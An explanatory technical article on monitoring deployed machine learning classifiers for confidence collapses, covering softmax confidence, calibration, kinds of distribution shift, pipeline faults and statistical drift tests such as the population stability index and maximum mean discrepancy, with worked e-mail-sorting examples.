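# Monitoring deployed machine learning models for sudden drops in confidence and diagnosing the causes

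## What does a model's confidence measure, and what can make it fall?

Machine learning monitoring means collecting data from a machine learning system in use and checking whether the system still does its job. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use these models to flag suspicious card payments, hospitals use them to warn of infections, and shops use them to sort customers' messages. Engineers test a model before release, but afterwards the people it serves change their habits, and other engineers change the software that supplies its data. Comparing every answer with the correct one would show whether the model still works, but the correct answers often arrive weeks later or never. The model's output is available immediately, and most models supply with each answer a number, called confidence, that indicates how sure the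 model is.

A confidence collapse is a sudden, large fall in average confidence over a batch of recent requests. A new group of customers, a broken data feed or a replacement model can cause one. To tell these causes apart, an operator has to know how the model's confidence is calculated.

### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. Take an online shop whose classifier sorts e-mails into billing, returns and delivery. It turns the words into numbers, passes those through layers of arithmetic and ends with one score for each class. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. With scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of billing is

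p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

Suppose a customer complains about a double charge, and the scores are 3.40, 0.85 and 0. Their exponentials are about 29.96, 2.34 and 1, which add up to 33.30. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Another customer is still waiting for the refund on a parcel that arrived broken. That message touches on all three subjects, and its scores are close together at 0.81, 0.56 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The probabilities always add up to one, even for a message that belongs in none of the three folders. If someone sends a job application, softmax spreads all of the probability over three wrong answers.

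Whether these numbers can be treated as probabilities depends on training. During training, a computer runs the model on examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The model gave the double-charge message a 0.90 probability of belonging to billing and 0.03 of belonging to delivery, so the penalty is 0.11 if the correct answer is billing and 3.51 if it is delivery. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates a standard result that the average penalty over the whole population is lowest only when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the answers given the input. A confidence of 0.90 is therefore an estimate, learned from past examples, that nine in ten messages like this one belong to billing.

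A model's confidence is an estimate. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce the training penalty further just by making its probabilities more extreme, so it may end up more confident than its accuracy on new messages justifies.

### Top probability, margin and entropy

There are several ways to boil a row of probabilities down to one number. The simplest is the top probability, the one that belongs to the chosen answer. The margin is the top probability minus the runner-up. Entropy takes in the whole row and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

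H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃).

High entropy means low confidence. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. Here are the shop's two e-mails, with two more outputs that show how the measures can disagree:

| Output | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
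| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

All three measures rank the double-charge message as the more confident case, but they differ on the bottom two rows. The top probability is the same in both. The output 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 has a far smaller margin, which indicates less confidence, but also a lower entropy, which indicates more, because the model gives one class almost no probability. The margin is more useful for detecting near-ties, and entropy is more useful for detecting outputs where probability is spread across all the classes. Maximum entropy depends on the number of classes (about 1.10 nats for three, 6.91 for a thousand), so raw entropies from models with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

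*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can cause low confidence. Data uncertainty comes from the case itself. The refund message, for example, is about both billing and returns, and further training would not change that. Model uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant examples, so more data would reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a model trained on a hundred dogs and one cat has very high confidence on dogs and very low confidence on cats. A softmax output combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. Operators usually have to accept this because, according to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), softmax confidence is the only measure of uncertainty that most neural networks provide. Language models apply softmax once for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a single reply has many probabilities.

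### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of a hundred answers given with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets about eighty right. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite amount of data can test this for every value of p, so engineers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. An invented table for 1,000 of the shop's e-mails might look like this:

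| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

This classifier is overconfident, mostly when its confidence is high. Its average confidence over the whole table is 0.72, but its accuracy is 0.66. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.06.

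*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that perfect calibration does not imply high accuracy. For example, if 70% of days in a town are dry, a weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of a dry day every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish dry days from wet ones. Errors can also cancel out within a calibration table. Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to both short and long e-mails, but gets 90% of the short ones right and 70% of the long ones. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy in that bin is 80%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) treats this cancelling as a basic weakness of any check that sorts predictions by confidence alone.

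In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that large neural networks were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the confidence of an old five-layer design closely matched its accuracy. The finding is now somewhat dated, as *VOLTA* (2026) points to a 2021 comparison in which newer image networks, including Vision Transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Operators therefore cannot infer calibration from a model's size and have to measure it on their own data. These measurements describe the data used to make them, and calibration may change when the data change.

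### Reference samples, production windows and late labels

An average confidence of 0.74 means little on its own, so operators compare it with the average on a reference sample, which is earlier data where they know the model works acceptably. The recent data, such as the last hour's or day's requests, is called the production window. If the shop's classifier averaged 0.91 over a good week in March and 0.74 over the past hour, operators need to explain the drop of 0.17.

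Whether confidence appears to have fallen depends partly on the reference data it is compared with. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists both training data and recent production data as references in use. Confidence can be higher on training data, for the reason already given, which can make a healthy window look like a fall. Recent production data may already contain the fault. An hour on Sunday night will also differ from a whole week even when nothing is wrong.

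Confidence would matter much less to operators if they could simply count errors, but that requires labels, the correct answers. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines label latency as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label, and distinguishes labels that are immediate, delayed or never available. The delay may be fixed, as with a monthly audit, or random. It is random, for example, when a model predicts whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy, because a purchase may follow a minute or two weeks later. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) notes that someone who has not bought by day seven has become less likely to buy at all. That person may still buy, though, so a monitor that treats everyone who has not yet bought as a non-buyer will count too many failures to buy.

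Sometimes labels arrive for only some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, an example that also appears in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). The bank's labels therefore come from a group that its own model helped to select. Accuracy within that group can look fine while the model keeps rejecting applicants who would have repaid.

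Confidence is worth monitoring because the data may shift unnoticed before labels arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists top softmax probability and softmax entropy among the signals used in place of accuracy when labels are missing.

### What can make confidence fall

An ordinary classifier that nobody has altered gives the same e-mail the same probabilities today as it did last month. If c(x) is its confidence on input x and P(x) is how often that input occurs, its expected confidence is the sum of c(x) × P(x) over all possible inputs. Apart from chance variation, the measured average can therefore fall only if the mix of inputs, P, changes or the function c changes.

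Inputs can differ because the world has changed. Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, probability theory allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which of these factors moves.

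**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model has seen few dim, low-contrast images, so its class scores for them may be closer together.

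**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu don't change. Suppose a diagnostic model trained mainly on colds has an average confidence of 0.95 on colds and 0.70 on flu. If flu rises from 5% of patients to 30%, average confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.88, even though the model's output for any given case is the same as before.

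**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and correct answers. *dashi* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors once defined it by signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and later by a score for failing organs, so a patient with the same measurements can count as septic under only one of the definitions. A pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged, so by the sum above it cannot change average confidence, however many answers it makes wrong. Average confidence changes only when the inputs change too, perhaps because doctors order different tests under the new definition. According to *dashi*, covariate and concept shift usually do occur together, which helps when monitoring confidence.

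Many authors use "drift" for "shift", "feature drift" or "data drift" for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" for label shift.

**A pipeline fault**, an error in the software that collects and prepares the data, gives the model wrong inputs even though the world hasn't changed. Suppose the shop also predicts which customers will come back, partly from their activity over the past week, which a nightly job adds up from clicks and visits. If the job fails one night and the software fills the empty column with zeros, every customer looks inactive. From the data alone, this resembles covariate shift because the inputs have changed. But the right response is to repair the job, since retraining the model on the zeros would build the fault into it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37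 practitioners at six organisations. It stresses that internal faults and outside events both appear as changes in the data, and that neither the source of a change nor its size shows whether anyone needs to act.

**A changed model** alters the function c directly. Many companies rent their models, and *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists unannounced updates by the provider as a separate type of failure. A new version can lower confidence without changing any answers. For example, Guo and colleagues recommend correcting overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant before the softmax step. If the shop's supplier introduced it with a constant of 2, the model's confidence on the double-charge message would fall from 0.90 to 0.68, but the message would still go to the billing folder.

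**A changed serving system** can also lower confidence, even if the model file is unchanged. The serving system is the software and hardware that runs the model and returns its answers. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes one that had 100 to 150 milliseconds for each request. Under heavy load, such as on the busiest day of a shop's sales, such systems skip the step that looks up extra information, work from partial inputs or send requests to a simpler model.

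A software release can introduce a new model and a new pipeline at the same time, and it can also coincide with a holiday rush.

### Why error rates and uptime stay normal

Operators of ordinary software monitor latency (how long a response takes), uptime, request volume and error rate. These measures work because broken software usually crashes, slows down or returns an error code. A model that receives a column of zeros does none of these things, because zero is a valid number. The arithmetic runs in the usual time, softmax returns three probabilities that add up to one, and the server reports success. Naveed and colleagues conclude in the 2026 review that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

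*FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in systems that serve language models, divides failures into loud and silent. Loud failures, such as crashes, timeouts and refused requests, set off alerts within minutes. In a silent failure, the system returns the web's standard success code, "200 OK", even though it may have dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model.

Nobody knows precisely how common silent failures are. Bajaj collected 36 verifiable public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and classed 53% as silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share could be well above or below that, because the sample is small and one researcher gathered it from cases serious enough to leave a public trace. The sample also necessarily excludes silent failures that nobody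 ever discovered.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* describes an overloaded system whose answers became more generic and occasionally wrong, even though response times stayed within their limit and the error rate was low. To find the fault, engineers had to correlate brief latency spikes with business figures from a separate monitoring system, such as how often customers went on to buy.

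## Does a fall in confidence mean that accuracy has fallen?

Often it does, but not always, and rarely by the same amount. The answer depends on calibration. Take the average confidence over a production window, subtract the accuracy over the same window, and call the difference the gap. Then

accuracy = average confidence − gap.

If the gap between confidence and accuracy (average confidence minus accuracy) stays the same when the data change, accuracy falls by as much as confidence. If the gap widens, accuracy falls further than confidence, and if it narrows, accuracy falls less and may even hold steady. Operators need labels to measure the gap.

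### Four ways the two can move

Suppose the shop's e-mail classifier had an accuracy of 0.88 in the good week in March, when its average confidence was 0.91. Here are four things that might happen next:

| Event | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good week in March | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| More customers send ambiguous messages | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The supplier makes the model less sure of the same answers | 0.74 | 0.88 | −0.14 |
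| Managers move broken parcels from returns to billing | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| New customers write much like the old ones | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Confidence and accuracy can fall together when more of the inputs are ambiguous. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92 on clear messages, and 0.55 and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. If one message in ten is ambiguous, the overall figures are 0.91 and 0.88. If the ambiguous share rises to just over half, they drop to 0.74 and 0.71. Confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount because the classifier is overconfident by three percentage points on both kinds of message.

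In one study of hospital records, low confidence would have correctly warned of poor predictions. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained several kinds of model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from each patient's first 48 hours. They left one group of patients out of the training data to test whether the models would be less certain about it. Only about 13% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been about 87% accurate. The researchers therefore measured the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard network scored about 0.85 on patients in general. On newborns, who were left out of training, most of the models scored between 0.34 and 0.38, and their higher uncertainty distinguished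 newborns from the other patients.

Confidence can fall without a fall in accuracy. This can happen when a model update introduces temperature scaling or when an operator switches to another type of model. CLIP and SigLIP, for example, classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that their raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities, which makes them underconfident. Replacing an ordinary classifier with one of these models would make confidence drop sharply at once, even if the new model made fewer mistakes. New inputs can also lower confidence without lowering accuracy if the model is right about them more often than its probabilities suggest.

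**Only accuracy falls.** Concept shift can do this, because average confidence is the sum of c(x) × P(x), in which the correct answers play no part. They do matter to accuracy. If a(x) is the probability that the model's answer to input x is correct, then

accuracy = Σ a(x) × P(x).

A change in P(Y | X) alters a(x) but not c(x). Suppose that out of every 1,000 messages, the classifier puts 150 about broken parcels in the returns folder, 140 of them correctly. The managers then reassign all messages about broken parcels to the billing team. All 150 answers are now wrong, so accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.74. The classifier still gives the same messages the same scores, so average confidence stays at 0.91. Margin and entropy are calculated from those scores, so they don't change either.

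When the inputs change, accuracy can also fall without a drop in confidence if the model is as confident about unfamiliar cases as about familiar ones. When Ulmer and colleagues left emergency admissions out of training, the models scored only 0.71 to 0.74 on those patients, and their uncertainty was hardly better than chance for identifying them. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because emergency patients made up 87% of the training data, so leaving them out left the models little to learn from.

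**Neither confidence nor accuracy falls.** The same researchers also trained models on records from one Boston hospital and tested them on records from many other American hospitals, then did the reverse. On a plot, the two sets of patients barely overlapped. A standard network still scored about 0.87 in both directions, slightly better than on data from the source it was trained on, and its uncertainty was not a reliable way to tell the two sources apart.

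Ulmer and colleagues left eleven patient groups out of the Boston data, and the models' uncertainty identified only one of them, newborns. Uncertainty was therefore a poor way to detect unfamiliar patients. This matters less if the goal is only to catch errors, because performance did not fall on some of the missed groups. For example, most of the models still scored about 0.85 on Black patients after training without them.

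### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A large family of neural networks becomes more confident as inputs become less like the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In the proof, ReLU steps divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each class score changes at a steady rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one score's lead over the others keeps growing. Softmax depends only on the differences between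 scores, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

For example, suppose the scores of two classes differ by 0.4α + 0.1. The top probability is 0.62 when α is 1, 0.98 when α is 10, and indistinguishable from 1 when α is 100. Dividing the scores by 2 only makes the probability approach 1 more slowly, and at α = 100 it is still above 0.99999999.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on images of random noise by multiplying the pixel values until a network gave 99.9% confidence to some class. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits, 8.1 for one that classified small photographs and 28.1 for one that read house numbers. The proof does not extend to transformers, the design behind most language models, because their layers do not compute piecewise linear functions. Operators therefore have to measure whether a transformer is overconfident on strange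 inputs.

Unlike pixel values, which have a fixed range, numbers in a table can be arbitrarily far from normal. For example, a pipeline fault that supplies prices in cents instead of euros multiplies a whole column by 100. Ulmer and colleagues simulated such faults in patient data by multiplying one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, with a hundred repetitions for each factor. Most of the models became more certain as the factor grew. Two simple methods that measure how unusual a patient's data are, without predicting survival, did detect the corruption. An alarm that responds only to falls in confidence would miss such a fault, so a sudden rise should trigger an alarm too.

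Even within the normal range of pixel values, confidence may fall much less than it should. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. None of its ten labels could be right, so accuracy fell from 91% to zero, but average confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.80. A confidence cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

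In one experiment, adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them, including on versions altered to provoke confidence, reduced the model's average confidence on images of house numbers to 0.26. Its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images but belong to other classes.

### Temperature scaling on familiar data

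The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training. With z for the list of class scores, the new confidence is

q = max softmax(z / T).

Engineers choose the temperature T that gives the smallest average training penalty on labelled examples they kept out of training. A value above 1 lowers every confidence, and a value below 1 raises it.

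For the double-charge e-mail, the penalty at T = 1 is 0.11 if billing is correct and 3.51 if delivery is. Raising T to 1.5 lowers billing's probability to 0.78 and raises delivery's to 0.08, so the penalties become 0.25 and 2.52. The penalty therefore rises slightly when the classifier is right and falls much more when it is wrong. If every message had these scores and belonged to either billing or delivery, T = 1.5 would give a lower average penalty than T = 1 once more than about one in eight belonged to delivery.

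Guo and colleagues found that fitting the single number T gave most of the improvement in calibration that more elaborate corrections could. For their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, fitting T cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of numbers, overfitted the calibration data and raised the error to 25.5%.

These results depend on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the examples used to choose T come from the same distribution as the data the model later receives. A collapse in confidence is often a sign that the two distributions now differ.

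### Calibration after the data change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tests what happens when the assumption fails. The researchers calibrated models on ordinary data and then altered the test data. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In a set of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones. They also gave a text classifier newsgroup posts on topics missing from its training data.

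The comparison included temperature scaling and ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the corrupted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
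|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift increased. On the images, temperature scaling was better than no correction, but its calibration error grew considerably with the intensity of the corruption. On the advertisements, it made calibration worse. Ensembles performed best on the shifted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

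When average confidence falls, whether it is above or below accuracy matters more than by how much. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks become even more overconfident under shift. In that case, accuracy falls further than confidence.

Salvador and colleagues also used the fall in confidence to improve calibration. They made five increasingly pixelated copies of a set of labelled images and found the best temperature for each copy and for the original. For new, unlabelled images, they computed the average confidence and used the temperature of the labelled set with the closest average. Averaging over a random sample of 100 new images worked about as well as using the full set. On black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, the calibration error was 22.3% without correction, 16.1% with ordinary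 temperature scaling and 10.7% with their method.

So average confidence can indicate the size of a shift, at least when the shift affects the model much as pixelation does. But on Office-Home, where the shifts were between photographs, clip art, product pictures and artistic images, the method's average error was 14.3%, slightly worse than the 14.0% without correction.

### The 2025 study of realistic image shifts

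Blur and pixelation are convenient for experiments, but a hospital is more likely to buy a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the change was of that more ordinary kind:

| Task | Classes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
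| Objects and living things | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location |
| Everyday photographs | 345 | Sketches, paintings and clip art in place of photographs |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and how common disease was |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Camera, country and how common disease was |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining method |

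The study compared five ways of training. The first used the standard penalty. The second, label smoothing, replaces a target probability of 1 with something slightly lower. The third, entropy regularisation, penalises outputs that concentrate on one class, and the fourth combines label smoothing with entropy regularisation. The fifth, focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with high probability. The study paired each of these with each of ten corrections applied after training, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy) and a recent method that computes a separate temperature for each image.

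Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models most by adding close-up photographs of textures to the calibration data, even for mammograms and tissue slides. They gave each texture a label that spread probability evenly over all the classes, and used about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images. Corrections with these extra images gave the best calibration after the shift on all eight tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as the recent method designed for shifted data.

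A likely reason is that confident answers about textures incur a large penalty, which pushes T up. A higher T lowers confidence on everything, which offsets the overconfidence that comes with a shift. This would also explain why the researchers found that calibration on familiar data got worse on several tasks, sometimes substantially. A single value of T cannot suit both familiar and shifted data if they need different amounts of correction.

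Without a correction after training, the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation worked best. For models trained from scratch, it gave the lowest calibration error after the shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on the two tasks with subgroup changes it halved the error of standard training. Neither method was as consistent alone. When the researchers applied a correction after training, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

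Fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging three models into an ensemble also helped. The advice about textures reverses for ensembles, because texture images often made their calibration worse. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

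However, calibration depends on the choice of foundation model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared networks for satellite images under three families of corruption at five levels of severity. In all 15 combinations, networks trained on satellite images had a larger calibration error than general-purpose ones because they were more overconfident, and they were no more accurate. The paper does not establish whether the satellite data caused the difference. A new training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower calibration error than most of its rivals on corrupted photographs. The paper also reports effective calibration for a language model fine-tuned on one set of science questions and tested on others.

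The 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues measured whether confidence matched accuracy on images, whereas the 2020 study by Ulmer and colleagues measured whether uncertainty could pick out unfamiliar patients in tables of hospital data. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so the 2025 study doesn't overturn the 2020 result, even though four of its eight tasks were medical.

### What a fall establishes without labels

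When a fall is too large to be due to chance, an operator can resend stored requests from the reference sample through the live system to find out whether the inputs or the function c changed. If the model's confidence on them has also dropped, the software or the model has changed, and accuracy may be unharmed. If it hasn't, the new requests differ from the old ones.

In that second case accuracy has probably fallen, and the image studies suggest that it has fallen further than confidence. This is only a tendency, and any method that estimates accuracy from confidence must assume something about the gap between them. Labelling a small sample gives more information about accuracy than a better formula would. If the shop's staff check 200 randomly chosen messages by hand and find 71% correct, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is small enough to rule out that accuracy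 is still at March's 88%.

Steady confidence is weaker evidence about accuracy than a fall in confidence is. Confidence can stay steady when there is a new rule about broken parcels, when a column of prices is in the wrong unit, or when a language model keeps repeating one phrase with great certainty. Only labels, or news of the rule, can reveal the rule change. Comparing the incoming prices with last month's would reveal the wrong unit.

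## How are recent inputs and outputs compared with a reference sample?

An operator compares a production window with a reference sample by choosing what to measure on each request, calculating a distance between the two, and setting a threshold above which the distance counts as a change. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It needs no labels, so it can detect an error within the hour, such as a column of prices in the wrong unit.

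### What to compare

The shop could first compare its raw inputs with the reference sample, checking e-mail length, language and the sender's country one column at a time. This works better for tables than for photographs or text, where a single pixel or word means little. For those, operators can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces from an input before it computes class scores. They can also compare the model's outputs, either the predicted classes or the confidences. CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays, tests the data stored with each image, features of the image itself and the model's outputs, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026).

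A model's outputs are fewer and easier to test than its inputs, but the model gives many different inputs the same confidence, so a test on outputs can miss a change in the inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore describes one test on a classifier's scores and another on its embeddings, which can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

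### Measuring the distance

Suppose the shop sorts its confidences into three bands. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of requests in each band. With pᵢ for the share in the reference sample and qᵢ for the share in the production window,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

| Confidence | Reference | Window | Difference | ln(window / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
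| Low | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |

The products add up to about 0.23. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. More than half of the total comes from the low band, whose share grew to two and a half times its former size.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bands. Let F(x) be the share of requests with a confidence of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two batches at any x:

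D = max |F_reference(x) − F_window(x)|.

In the shop's case, 40% of the reference sample and 60% of the window fall at or below the top of the middle band, so D is at least 0.20. The exact value depends on how the confidences are distributed within the bands.

Both measures handle one number per request. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles a whole list of numbers, such as an embedding. It starts from a measure of similarity between two requests, called a kernel, which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With x and x′ for two different reference requests, and y and y′ for two different recent ones,

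MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

For example, suppose two old e-mails have confidences 0.9 and 0.8, two new ones have 0.5 and 0.4, and σ = 0.1. The similarity is 0.90 within each pair and averages 0.22 between old and new e-mails, so MMD² is 0.90 + 0.90 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.36. If both batches came from the same distribution, MMD² would be zero on average.

An MMD value is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the kernel. Operators can set a threshold with a permutation test, which pools the two batches, randomly splits the requests into new batches of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one. It estimates the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing has changed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is called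 significant.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when batches are large, since two batches of 100,000 requests contain about 20 billion pairs. A shortcut called random Fourier features uses randomly chosen waves to convert each request into a few hundred numbers. It then averages these numbers over each batch and measures the distance between the two averages. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), the shortcut led to the same decisions as exact MMD in all three scenarios tested, with much less computation.

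### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Instead of choosing a distance measure, an operator can train a second model to predict whether a request comes from the reference sample or the production window. The operator takes equally many requests from each, trains the model on half of them and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model should be right about half the time. If it is right on 116 of 200 test requests, the two sets of requests probably differ, because random guessing would give a count at least that far from 100 only about 3% of the time.

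A classifier trained to distinguish recent requests from reference requests can pick up any pattern its design allows it to learn, including combinations of columns. The requests it most confidently classifies as new are good to read first. But it must be retrained for each comparison, which uses half of the data. It will also separate the two batches perfectly if the data include a date or a running order number, even if the customers have not changed.

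### Where the customary thresholds come from

Most users of the stability index read a value below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as substantial change. These bands come from credit scoring, where banks check whether their current customers resemble those used to build a model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces the bands to Lewis, who wrote an introduction to credit scoring in 1994. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, instead puts the upper cut-off at 0.2, so the shop's 0.23 would count as a significant change rather than a moderate one.

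Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the customary cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the rate of false alarms at any fixed value depends on the number of bands and the sizes of the samples. Yurdakul and Naranjo had already worked out the correct threshold. With n requests in the reference sample, m in the window and r bands, the quantity

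PSI × nm / (n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. For three bands, chance alone pushes it above 5.99 only 5% of the time. The threshold for the index is therefore 5.99 × (1/n + 1/m). With 40 e-mails in each batch that is 0.30, and a value of 0.23 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each it is 0.012, and 0.23 is overwhelming evidence of a change. For ten bands, the thresholds that Ba reproduces run from 0.338 for two batches of 100 to 0.034 for two batches of 1,000.

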